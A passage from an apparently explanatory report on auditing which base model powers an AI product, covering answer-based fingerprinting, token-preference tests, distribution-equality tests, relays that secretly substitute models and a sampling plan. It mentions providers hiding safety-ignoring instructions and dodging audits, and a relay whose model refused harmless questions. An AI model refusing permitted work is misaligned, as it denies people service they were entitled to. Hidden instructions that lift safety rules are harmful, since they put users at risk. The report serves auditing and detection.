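All of these methods test for inherited weights, so they are not designed to detect distillation. Dogwood, the invented product that runs a copy of Orbit fine-tuned on Nova's answers, would match Orbit and look unrelated to Nova. To find the connection with Nova, the auditor would have to study the text Dogwood produces.

A model labeled "distilled" can still share weights with the model it imitates. DistilGPT2 is a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2, and its score against GPT-2 was 1 × 10⁻⁶³ in Zhu and colleagues' robust test, probably because its developers started with some of GPT-2's layers instead of random numbers. An auditor should therefore run a weight test even when a company says it only distilled another model.

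## Identifying a model from its answers alone

An auditor who can only question a product can still compare its answers with those of known models, in five steps.

1. Collect the models that might be behind the product and record their answers. This reference set should cover several system prompts, which are the instructions that a developer puts ahead of the user's message.
2. Choose questions that different models answer differently, but that each model answers in much the same way every time.
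3. Ask the product each question several times, in new conversations.
4. Compare its answers with the reference set and rank the candidates.
5. Accept the top candidate only if it is closer to the product than unrelated models normally are. Otherwise, record "none of these".

The last option matters when counting base models. If the software has to pick a name from its list, a market with many unlisted base models would appear to run on a few listed ones.

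### LLMmap's eight questions

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) based *LLMmap* on an old technique from network security, in which a tester identifies a computer's operating system from its replies to unusual messages. They assembled about 50 candidate questions and used a search algorithm to pick eight that worked well together.

Some of the questions considered in the study are about the model itself, such as who created it, and the answers are often false. SOLAR-10.7B gave its name as GPT-3, and Qwen2-7B, an Alibaba model, answered "DeepMind". Only one of the models tested, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version. But a false answer is still useful if it is consistent. Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered "Phi", so the mistake helps to tell them apart. Other questions are requests for something harmful, because models word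 their refusals differently. Others mix several languages in one sentence.

Pasquini and colleagues then simulated applications built on 42 model versions, each in 75 configurations with different system prompts and sampling settings. About a fifth of the configurations also used retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, or included instructions to reason step by step. LLMmap converts each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers, and a small neural network predicts the model from all eight question-answer pairs.

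The test applications used system prompts and templates that the network had not seen in training. LLMmap identified the right version 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% with three. It did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it often confused with Smaug, a fine-tuned version of the same model. Confusing the two counts as an error in the study but would not change a count of base models.

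Another version of LLMmap can recognize new models without retraining. It reduces a model's eight answers to a signature of 384 numbers and looks for the nearest signature in a database. To add a model, the auditor asks it the eight questions and stores the signature. This version was right 91% of the time for models used in its training and 81% for models that were only in the database. A separate classifier that checks whether a model is missing from the database was right about 82% of the time.

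### LLMmap in later tests

The 95.3% was measured on 42 versions that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. Researchers who re-ran LLMmap on other models and tasks got much weaker results.

*Invisible Traces* (Bhardwaj and Mishra, 2025) simulated applications in the same way, but with its own 60 system prompts and a different set of models. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used LLMmap to tell derivatives of Llama-3-8B from derivatives of other models. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMmap would recognise each of 16 commercial model services when comparing it with itself. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to rank the possible parents of 22 models.

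| Test | Task for LLMmap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Name one of 42 known versions | 95.3% correct |
| Bhardwaj and Mishra | Name the model behind a simulated application | 74.8% correct |
| Hu and colleagues | Find fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B | 79% found, 8% false matches |
| Hu and colleagues | Find quantized versions of Llama-3-8B | 33% found, 56% false matches |
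| Fang and colleagues | Recognise a service as itself | 5 of 16 wrongly called different |
| *Beyond QA Matching* | Find a model's parent | Ranked first for 5 of 22, in the top three for 11 |

The tasks differ, so the rows don't show a steady decline. Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap to identify model versions, but in most later tests it had to recognise related models or judge whether two services were the same. An auditor looking for a base model does need to recognise related models, and on the quantized models LLMmap matched unrelated models more often than related ones.

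System prompts, retrieval and sampling all make the task harder. A system prompt can tell the model to answer in two sentences or to discuss nothing but flights. With retrieval, much of the answer may repeat the documents. Sampling adds randomness, which the developer controls with a setting called temperature, T. If the model gives token i the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

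If two possible tokens score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 99% at 0.2. A few repetitions are enough to show the model's preferred answer at low temperatures, but the auditor needs many more at high ones.

Fang and colleagues tested LLMmap on five models in six configurations, which varied the role prompt, temperature and retrieval. It wrongly classified a model as different from itself in 19 of 30 trials and missed 14 of 60 real differences. The configurations can't fully explain the errors, because LLMmap failed to match three of the five models to themselves even with no role prompt, no retrieval and a temperature of 0.

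Bhardwaj and Mishra also tried to get the model to name itself. One model repeatedly questioned the application while a second judged the replies. This method identified the right model 32% of the time, and never when that model was Qwen.

### Ordinary conversation

An auditor can also use everyday prompts instead of trick questions, which are more likely to trigger a product's filters. Bhardwaj and Mishra trained a classifier on models' answers to everyday prompts, and it was right 79.5% of the time when given eight answers. Combining it with LLMmap raised this to 85.7%.

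In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had a small model hold ordinary conversations with chatbots about topics such as customer support and negotiation. They collected 240,000 conversations with six models under 40 system prompts, then trained a classifier on word choice, punctuation and sentence length. The classifier identified the model with 98% accuracy from a few turns, and distinguished OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from GPT-OSS-120B 95% of the time.

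The 98% accuracy is for choosing among only six models, with about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and system prompt. A real product has a system prompt that the auditor has never seen and perhaps a model that isn't on the list. White and colleagues could not measure accuracy on real products because the companies don't disclose their base models.

They therefore trained a second tool to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same system prompt. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The tool scored 0.77 with one conversation per agent and 0.94 with 50. In August 2026 they tried it on the chatbots of five airlines, after removing the airlines' names and scrambling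 the destinations, and it scored between 0.87 and 0.93.

This tool can show that a product has changed or that two brands sell the same chatbot, but it can't count base models. In the main test, every pair of different agents shared a base model and differed only in the system prompt, so two products judged "different" may still share a base model.

### How finely can answers separate related models?

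*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested how similar two models can be before a classifier confuses them. In the eight-way test, the classifier had to identify which model wrote a single answer. Each model came from a different family, and they included DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4.

| Models to choose from | Text | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
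| Eight families | Original | 81.4% | 12.5% |
| Eight families | Without formatting, punctuation, capitals, opening and closing words | 67.0% | 12.5% |
| Eight families | Paraphrased by another model | 71.9% | 12.5% |
| Eight families | Paraphrased, then stripped in the same way | 55.9% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | Original | 61.4% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled student, Minitron 4B | Original | 74.6% | 50% |
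| Mistral-NeMo 12B and its distilled student, Minitron 8B | Original | 99.6% | 50% |

Much of the signal survived heavy editing, so headings and stock openings are only part of it. The type of question mattered more. Accuracy was 95% for arguments and advice, but 36% for rewriting a text and 39% for combining several sources, where the prompt supplies most of the content. A product that only summarises documents would therefore be hard to identify. A classifier trained on English answers was right only 35% of the time on Persian answers and 39% on Mandarin ones, so the reference set should be in the product's language.

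Asking more questions helps. If each answer pointed to the right model 81% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority of five answers would be right about 95% of the time. In practice the errors won't be independent, because the same system prompt or fine-tuning affects every answer.

A test can accurately tell two models apart even when they share a base model. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with LoRA and found that the stronger the adaptation, the easier it was to tell the fine-tuned models from the originals. An auditor who treated every distinguishable model as a separate base would count far too many, so a tool for counting base models has to ignore the differences that fine-tuning creates.

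### Preferences between tokens

Hu and colleagues designed LLMPrint to detect a trait that fine-tuning does not change. For each prompt, it measures only which of two chosen tokens the model is more likely to produce first. An algorithm adjusts the prompt until the base model is slightly more likely to produce one of the two tokens than the other, and unlikely to produce anything else. Because the difference is slight, there is little reason to expect an unrelated model to share it.

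The fingerprint consists of about 300 such preferences. The auditor gives the same prompts to the suspect model and calculates the share of preferences that match. To set a threshold, the auditor does the same with models known to be unrelated and computes

threshold = μ + zσ,

where μ is their average agreement, σ is the standard deviation and z determines how strict the test is. If unrelated models agreed with the invented base model Nova on 55% of the prompts, with a standard deviation of 5 points, z = 3 would give a threshold of 70%.

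Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five starting models and 693 variants, 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantized. Using text alone, it matched 87% to 96% of the fine-tuned variants and 81% to 98% of the quantized ones to their starting models, depending on the starting model. The false-match rate never exceeded 1.5%. Most of the fine-tuned variants it missed had lost a lot of general ability, so they differed from their starting models more than fine-tuned variants usually do.

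The auditor needs the base model's weights to construct LLMPrint's prompts, which rules out closed models unless their developer constructs the prompts. When only the output text was available, Hu and colleagues repeated each prompt 100 times, for a total of 30,000 requests per suspect. They also tested models from Hugging Face rather than finished products, and a product's own instructions could change the first token.

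One of the five starting models, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, is a derivative of a Qwen mathematics model. The unrelated models in the test all came from the other four starting models. The low rate of false matches therefore doesn't show whether LLMPrint can tell a model from a close relative, such as another model fine-tuned from the same Qwen parent.

### Lists of likely tokens

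Wu and colleagues' method, TokenPrint, compares models' 20 most likely next tokens. Because the scores depend partly on the tokenizer, they calculate an excess similarity, which is the overlap between two models' lists for the same prompt minus the overlap for different prompts.

| Relationship between the models | Average excess similarity |
|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 0.35 |
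| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.33 |
| Same family, different size | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.25 |
| No known relationship | 0.17 |

This scale helps interpret a score, but the ranges behind the averages overlap, so Wu and colleagues advise against using the averages as thresholds for single pairs. Instead, they rank candidate bases. They ranked 33 candidates for each of five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The correct base came first for one model and second for the other four.

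The result is somewhat better for a count of base models. In two of the four other cases, the top candidate was the chat version of the correct base, which would have led the auditor to the right group. In the last two, it was a model with a different base. The method pointed to the right base model in three of the five cases and to the right developer in all five.

Wu and colleagues also removed the correct base and its closest relatives from the candidates. In four of the five cases, the top candidate then led the second by less than 1%. A tiny lead may therefore indicate that the correct base is not among the candidates, though the researchers say that choosing a cut-off would require a separate set of models.

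TokenPrint normally uses a model's internal numbers near the last layer, but it also works on final outputs. The AUC for recognising models from the same group was 0.90 with the top 20 output tokens and 0.87 with the top five, so TokenPrint could be used on a service that returns the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Temperature doesn't affect the result, because it changes the probabilities but not their order. However, the tests used bare prompts such as "The capital of Bhutan is", while a wrapper would add its own instructions.

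*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) builds family trees of models from their outputs. It adapts a method from genetics that estimates how closely two populations are related by comparing how common each variant of a gene is in both. PhyloLM treats prompts like genes and the tokens that models produce like their variants. It converts the similarity of the models' outputs into a distance, then groups the closest models into branches. The trees broadly reproduced the known relationships among 111 open and 45 closed models.

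A tree shows which models are closest to each other but not whether they are related, because the algorithm has to attach every model somewhere, even one that shares no ancestor with the rest. The distances also predicted models' benchmark scores, so an auditor should check that models on the same branch weren't grouped just because they have similar ability.

Wu and colleagues compared TokenPrint with a score based on PhyloLM. For each prompt, this score adds up √(Pₐ(t) × P_b(t)) over all tokens t, where Pₐ and P_b are the probabilities from the two models. Identical models score 1. On 26 models, the PhyloLM-based score had an AUC of 0.77 for recognising models from the same group, compared with 0.94 for TokenPrint. The comparison comes from TokenPrint's own developers and covers few models.

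### Obscure facts

Nearly all models correctly name the capital of France. If a fact is obscure enough, a model will give a different answer each time. For facts between these extremes, a model repeats one answer, right or wrong, that other models often don't give. Fang and colleagues' Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting (KBF) uses these facts. They designed it to check whether relays serve the model they advertise, but an auditor can use it on any product that answers factual questions.

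KBF prompts a known reference model to propose obscure facts with numerical answers. It then repeats each question under different settings and keeps those whose answers stay the same. In a trial with four models, each reproduced its own answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the others gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time. With common facts, the other models matched 78% to 96% of the answers. With facts that were too obscure, a model matched its own earlier answers only 39% to 45% of the time.

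KBF next measures how often the reference model gives a different answer when asked the same question again. Suppose it changes 4 of 200 answers, or 2%. The true rate could be higher, so KBF uses the one-sided 99% upper confidence bound, which is 5.7% here. If the product then differs from the reference on 20 of the 200 answers, a 5.7% rate would produce at least that many differences with a probability of about 0.011. KBF rejects a match when this probability is below 0.05, so it would report a different model.

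In tests on 16 commercial services, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, KBF detected the difference in all 155 pairs that Fang and colleagues counted and never reported a difference between a service and itself. It also made no errors in the 90 trials with varied roles, temperatures and retrieval that LLMmap had done poorly on. In September 2026 the researchers added newer models and ran 28 more comparisons of a model with itself, again with no false alarms. Once the questions were ready, an audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive of the new models, cost about $0.67.

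KBF would suit the invented product Acorn, which is a wrapper around Nova. If Acorn's answers closely matched Nova's, that would be good evidence that Acorn sends its requests to Nova. A mismatch would be weaker evidence about the base model, because KBF checks for one particular model. Cedar, which runs a fine-tuned copy of Nova, might answer differently and fail the test even though Nova is its base.

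### The order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the fact that models tend to memorize examples from late in training better than early ones. A model therefore retains a faint record of the order of its training data, and its derivatives inherit that record. The title compares this record to a palimpsest, a manuscript scraped clean and written over, with traces of the older text still visible.

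To test whether Cedar descends from Nova, the auditor takes examples from Nova's training data, estimates the probability that Cedar's model assigns to each one, and checks whether examples from later in Nova's training tend to have higher probabilities. If Nova's developer shuffled the data at random, any such tendency in an unrelated model would be due to chance, whatever the data contains. The auditor can therefore calculate a p-value without a reference set of unrelated models. The weight test that shuffles hidden units relies on the same reasoning.

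The method also avoids a weakness of TokenPrint, where models that shared only training data had the highest average score. Two models trained on the same data in different random orders should test as unrelated. But the auditor has to know the order, and few developers publish it, so only the developer could run the test on most commercial base models. OLMo's order is published, but the researchers still needed help from two people to reconstruct the training data.

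### Why distillation makes unrelated models answer alike

Most of these methods compare answers, and a distilled student has learned to copy its teacher's. For a given piece of text, let P(t) be the probability that the teacher's next token is t, and Q(t) the student's. Training reduces

−Σ P(t) log Q(t),

which is lowest when Q equals P for every token. With unlimited data and a large enough student, the two models would give the same answers no matter which random weights they started from.

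In practice, distillation falls well short of that. Wu and colleagues compared several models with DeepSeek-V3 by the most common first token in each model's answers to each of the 250 prompts. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 69% of the time. DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B agreed 79% of the time, although it has none of DeepSeek-V3's weights. But Qwen3-14B, which was not one of DeepSeek's distilled models, agreed 86% of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute the broader pattern to data that Chinese developers have in common, so agreement with a suspected teacher is not enough to show distillation either.

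Distillation also helps explain the false names that Pasquini and colleagues collected. They found that models usually misname themselves because their developers trained them on other models' outputs, most often OpenAI's. An auditor who believed those answers would mistake the model that supplied the training data for the product's base model.

The invented product Dogwood runs on Orbit, fine-tuned on Nova's answers. If those answers were mostly about customer service, Dogwood should sound like Nova on that subject and more like Orbit on subjects the training didn't cover. An auditor should therefore ask about many subjects and look at each subject's results separately, because an average would hide the difference. The reference set should also include both suspected bases and some of their known derivatives. Results from Modarres and colleagues suggest that this can work, since their classifier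 could still tell student models from their teachers.

If the evidence remains mixed, the auditor should report that Dogwood behaves like Nova but that its base model is undetermined. The training-order test doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model trained on Nova's answers isn't strictly independent of Nova's training either.

Bhardwaj and Mishra point out that some applications route requests among several models or have one model edit another's output. The auditor may then get a blend that matches no model in the reference set. Providers can also disguise a model's answers, so a failure to match does not prove that two products have different base models.

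### A token-count test that failed on new pairs

*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested whether the token counts that many services report could show that two models belong to the same family. The method is cheap because the model has to produce only one token per request.

Chen sent the same 30 texts to two services and subtracted one count from the other for each text. If both use the same tokenizer, the difference should be constant, because a hidden system prompt adds the same number of tokens every time. The score is

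s = (texts with the most common difference) / (texts with a count from both services).

Suppose five texts come to 12, 20, 31, 45 and 50 tokens on one service and 19, 27, 38, 53 and 57 on the other. The differences are 7, 7, 7, 8 and 7, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8.

The study covered 24 pairs of services. Chen used 12 to develop the test and held out the other 12. Each set had six same-family pairs and six different-family pairs, and Chen measured every pair three times. In the development set, same-family pairs scored 0.79 or more and different-family pairs scored 0.53 or less, so Chen fixed the threshold between them, at 0.725.

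Half the measurements on the holdout pairs were unusable because some services limited the number of requests, Google's Gemini models didn't return a token count, and one service was unavailable under the account's data policy. Only six pairs had enough data in all three rounds.

| Holdout pairs | Total | Usable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Different families | 6 | 2 | 2 |

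The two misses were a pair of Qwen 3.8 models, which scored 0.54, and dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, which scored 0.43. Undated versions of the same two DeepSeek models had passed in development with a score of 0.79. The counts can't show whether the cause was a new tokenizer, a different chat format or the provider's handling of requests. With so few pairs, the test's true detection rate for same-family pairs could be anywhere from 15% to 85%.

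Chen concludes that a high score is good evidence of a shared tokenizer and request format, but that a low score doesn't rule out a family connection. The test is even weaker for counting base models, because Chen took the family labels from product names, and models of different sizes in one family may have started from separate random weights. Some of the pairs counted as matches in development may therefore have had different base models.

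Chen's most useful rule for other audits is that missing data is not evidence of a difference. A measurement with too few valid counts gets no score, because a score of zero would mean that the auditor had observed a difference. In this study, a measurement needed at least 20 valid pairs of counts and 80% coverage to be scored.

If Chen had instead treated the six unusable pairs as different, the test's record on different-family pairs would have risen from two out of two to six out of six, because four of the unusable pairs really were from different families. Its record on same-family pairs would have fallen from two out of four to two out of six. Both changes would have come from blocked requests and blank fields, not from new evidence about the models.

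The same applies when a product refuses a question, changes the subject or gives an answer that software can't read. KBF leaves such answers out of its calculation, but an auditor still needs a minimum number of usable answers. If an airline's chatbot declines 240 of 250 factual questions because they have nothing to do with flights, the auditor has only ten answers and should record the product's base model as unknown.

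## Resellers and routers that hide or switch the model

Even a confident identification covers only the requests the auditor sent. The service may send another customer's requests to a different model, or move everyone to a new one next week.

### How one product can run on several models

A relay receives a request for a named model, looks up the name in its own settings and forwards the request to a provider. If the provider doesn't answer, the relay may retry or switch to another. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *KeyPooling* that relays can be nested, with one buying from another and each making its own choices. The customer sees only the first relay. OpenRouter, a well-known relay, reports handling more than 200 trillion tokens a month.

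A company can also use a router that chooses a model for each request. Suppose a product called Birch sends easy-looking requests to Pico, a cheap model, and the rest to Nova. If 80% of requests look easy, Birch mostly runs on Pico. But an auditor who asks only obscure factual questions might reach Nova every time and never find out about Pico. Other routers choose whichever host is cheapest at that moment. The hosts may all run the same base model, though one may run a quantized copy.

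An auditor can start by checking whether such a service gives the same distribution of answers as a known model, meaning the same possible answers with the same probabilities. Comparing one answer from each can't settle this, because each answer is a random sample.

### Two tests for equal distributions

Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced one such test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The auditor sends the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the answers character by character. The score, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

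MMD² = S₁ + S₂ − 2S₁₂,

where S₁ is the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, S₂ is the same for the service, and S₁₂ is the average similarity between one answer from each. If both run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the score close to zero. Averages of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.50 would give 0.60 + 0.62 − 1.00 = 0.22.

To get a p-value, the auditor mixes the two sets of answers to each prompt, divides them at random and recalculates the score. The p-value is again (k + 1)/(n + 1), so 500 random divisions can give a value as low as 0.002.

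Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, warn that a dishonest provider could recognise the unusual pattern of requests and send them to the genuine model. Their own test uses ordinary chat prompts and sends each one only once:

1. Send 100 prompts to the service.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with a local copy of the claimed model.
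3. Score every answer with the local copy. For each token in the answer, find its position in the local model's ranking of likely next tokens, take the logarithm, and average the results.
4. For each prompt, calculate the share of local answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
5. Check whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the claimed model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones. The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

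ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²,

where n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest share. With four prompts, evenly spread shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.02. Shares of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, which bunch near the top, give 0.61, enough to reject a match at the 5% level.

| | MMD test | Rank test |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in Zhu and colleagues' comparison | 10 prompts, 10 times each | 100 prompts, once each |
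| What the auditor compares the service with | Answers from a trusted copy or the official service | A local copy that gives token probabilities |
| Closed models | Possible, with official access | Not possible |

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that secretly replaces a share of the answers, and varied the share from none to all. Averaged over all shares, the rank test detected a 4-bit quantized copy of Google's Gemma-2-9B 39% of the time, and the MMD test 21%. Both tests nearly always missed 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. The rank test was much better at detecting hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, averaging 86% to 90%.

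This sensitivity can mislead anyone counting base models. A 4-bit copy of Gemma and a copy with hidden instructions both have the same base model as the original. For Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's hosted service, the MMD test reported a difference every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers put the space back, the test reported a difference 21% of the time. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show that the base model has changed.

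### Relays behind published research

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied relays that sell access to closed models in regions where the developers don't offer it. These relays don't document where they send requests. The researchers searched the code behind papers from two 2024 conferences, then looked for other projects that used the same web addresses. They found 17 relays and 187 papers that used them. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the relays, and four of the 17 have since shut down.

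Between September and December 2025, the researchers bought access to eight models from each of three relays and tested all 24 with LLMmap, the eight-question identification method. For 11 of them (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model.

Seven of the 11 mismatches were with another model from the same developer. For example, two of the three relays appeared to sell Gemini 2.5 Flash as Gemini 2.0 Flash. One of those two and the third relay appeared to provide DeepSeek's non-thinking model in place of its thinking one, which may not change the base model. In the other four mismatches, the closest match was a different developer's model: GLM-4-9B for GPT-5 at two relays, Qwen2.5-7B for GPT-4o-mini, and Gemma-2-9B for DeepSeek-Chat.

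The two GLM matches are doubtful. GLM-4-9B is a small model, yet both relays' "GPT-5" scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real one on a mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B, which is of similar size, got 3.33% on the same problems. A nine-billion-parameter model could not plausibly come so close to GPT-5, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can sometimes perform about as well as the advertised model. LLMmap may have picked GLM because its database contained no closer match.

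The researchers tested LLMmap on six services they had set up themselves, three honest and three that substituted another model. It was right 96% of the time and raised false alarms 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce about 0.7 false alarms, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11 that LLMmap flagged. But hidden instructions, which the test services did not have, could explain some of them. The researchers also ran the MMD test on four sets of questions, and it rejected a match in 40 of 66 comparisons. On the six test services, it had missed 19% of the substitutions.

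LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three relays, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays served the right base model but reduced or switched off its thinking to save money.

### Ten gateways in one snapshot

A service that switches models on only some requests can look normal on average, so it helps to classify each answer separately. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this for ten commercial relays. They asked each model 55 questions on mathematics, science, geography and recent events, repeating each question five times. They then used classifiers trained on official answers to estimate whether each answer came from the advertised model, based on features such as correctness,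 the number of reasoning steps and the use of mathematical notation.

The classifier for GPT-5 recognised 97% of the official service's answers. Nine of the relays offered GPT-5, and the classifier recognised between 89% and 97% of the answers from five of them, but between 13% and 71% from the other four. One relay scored 86% for GPT-4o and only 35% for GPT-5, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about the others on the same relay.

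The 13% could mean that about one request in eight reached GPT-5, or that another model answered every request and sometimes resembled GPT-5. Added instructions could also have lowered the figure. Lin and colleagues therefore treat low scores as a sign of possible substitution and describe their results as a snapshot.

They also held 25-turn conversations in which the model had to remember its assigned identity and a user's preference. GPT-4o passed the final check in all five runs on the official service, but in only two on one relay. The relay may have used a weaker model or cut off the start of the conversation to save tokens. Another relay charged 63% more than its published prices implied.

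### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on 20 relays

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested current models through 20 relays and then retested the same relays. Ten relays charged less than the official price for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and ten charged the same or more. The relays weren't chosen at random, and the sample left out those that required cryptocurrency or had no English interface.

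For each model, they chose 25 questions that the model usually answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times on both the relay and the official service, and compared the number of correct answers. They flagged a relay if the difference was statistically significant, or if it was at least 20 percentage points and close to significant.

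Seven of the ten low-price relays were flagged for at least one model, compared with two of the ten others. The difference had a p-value of 0.07, so the link with price is suggestive at best. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and accuracy among their relays.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. Six relays had flags both times, but seven combinations gained or lost one. These five show how differently the results could develop:

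| Relay and model | Price | Gap in first round | Gap in second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| R20, Claude Opus 5 | Low | 59 points | 58 points |
| R17, GPT-6 Astra | Low | 24 points | 3 points |
| R12, Claude Opus 5 | Low | 2 points | 21 points |
| R10, Claude Opus 5 | Same | 19 points | 20 points |
| R02, GPT-6 Astra | Same | −2 points | 25 points |

The study does not show that any of these relays served a different model. R12's gap came from refusals of harmless questions and disappeared when the researchers left those refusals out. R10 wraps requests in instructions for a coding assistant, which could explain its lower score. The evidence of a switch is strongest for R02. In the second round, it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not been awarded yet, but answered the same questions correctly on other attempts. An older model may have been handling some of its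 traffic.

Token counts also suggest that some relays add instructions. For a request that the official Astra service counted as 36 tokens, three relays reported about 4,400. A long hidden system prompt could explain the difference, but the relays could also have inflated their counts. All five relays that reported more than 4,000 extra tokens had flags in both rounds.

An unflagged relay could still be substituting a model. When Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of Astra's official answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time, compared with 78% when they replaced half.

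### Users' conversations sent to Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their users' conversations to Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company says it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and lists distillation as one of seven categories. Dellinger reports in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (2026) that Anthropic counted more than 23 million user inputs from Moonshot between May and July (about 250,000 a day) and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days in July (about 860,000 a day).

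If users received Claude's answers, Claude was one of the models behind the product. If Moonshot's own model Kimi answered and Moonshot sent a copy of the conversation to Claude afterwards, Claude was only a source of training data. The second reading fits Anthropic's statement better, since Anthropic accuses the labs of having "fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude." A Reuters report by Jayaprakash describes live customer conversations going through Claude, but also gives training data as the purpose. An auditor should record the case as alleged distillation and not list Claude as a base model of either product.

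The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot and DeepSeek and is the only party that can see the traffic on its side. Dellinger's article includes no response from either company. It cites a report by The Information that China's internet regulator, the CAC, questioned executives from several AI companies and then narrowed its inquiry to these two. The regulator is reportedly concerned that they exposed users' data, which Anthropic says included names, email addresses and company information.

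Outsiders could test the first reading because both companies publish model weights. If Claude had answered a large share of users' requests, the chatbot's answers should differ from those of a local copy of the published model. Testers would first have to rule out differences caused by the chatbot's instructions.

### Ox Alpha

Sometimes a router openly offers a model without naming its developer. In August 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha, which accepted about a million tokens of input, appeared on OpenRouter. According to OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026), the developer chose to remain anonymous during the preview, and OpenRouter only passed requests on. The developer also kept users' prompts and the model's answers, according to Constantin's *A free AI model is winning over developers* (2026).

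The leading theory was that Ox Alpha came from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, which had tested an earlier model anonymously. A rival analysis of the tokenizer wrongly pointed to Microsoft. On 26 August Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha was a preview of its GLM-5.3-Flash, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Confirms Ox Alpha as Its GLM-5.3-Flash Model* (2026).

An audit on 22 August should have listed Ox Alpha's base model as unknown, no matter how many people thought Z.ai had made it. The announcement confirmed that Z.ai made the model, but left open whether Z.ai trained it from random starting weights or adapted an earlier GLM model. Until the auditor knows which, they shouldn't count Ox Alpha as a new base model.

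### A sampling plan

Suppose Birch's relay uses a substitute on one day in five. An auditor who sends 1,400 requests on a single day has a 20% chance of picking such a day. With 100 requests on each of 14 randomly chosen days, the chance that at least one visit falls on a substitute day is

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁴ = 0.96.

The same formula applies to individual requests. If the relay diverts 5% of them at random, 59 requests give a 95% chance that at least one goes to the substitute. Recognising that an answer came from the substitute takes many more requests, as the results for Luna show.

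The auditor should vary the time of day and use several accounts, opened separately, because a relay can treat customers differently. One relay changed Wu and colleagues' access partway through the first round, and they had to discard the incomplete data. All their requests came from the United States, so the relays may have treated customers elsewhere differently. The prompts should resemble the product's normal traffic and include both easy and hard requests, in case a router sends them to different models.

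Each visit needs fresh answers from the official service on the same day. Otherwise, an update to the official model could look like a switch by the relay. Comparing two batches of official answers with each other is also useful because it shows how often the test raises a false alarm. Wu and colleagues didn't do this for their second round, so they couldn't tell how many of the seven changes were false alarms.

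Repeated visits raise the chance of a false alarm. At a significance cut-off of 0.05, 14 visits to an honest relay have a 51% chance of producing at least one. Dividing the cut-off by the number of visits, to 0.0036, brings the overall chance back to about 5%. After a mismatch, the auditor should first repeat the test with the same settings. Zhang and colleagues recommend running a few short checks between full visits, either every day or every few thousand requests.

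The results go into a dated log, with the raw answers, settings and reported token counts saved alongside. For Birch, it might look like this:

| Date | Account | Compared with | Result | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A | Nova | No difference found | Consistent with Nova |
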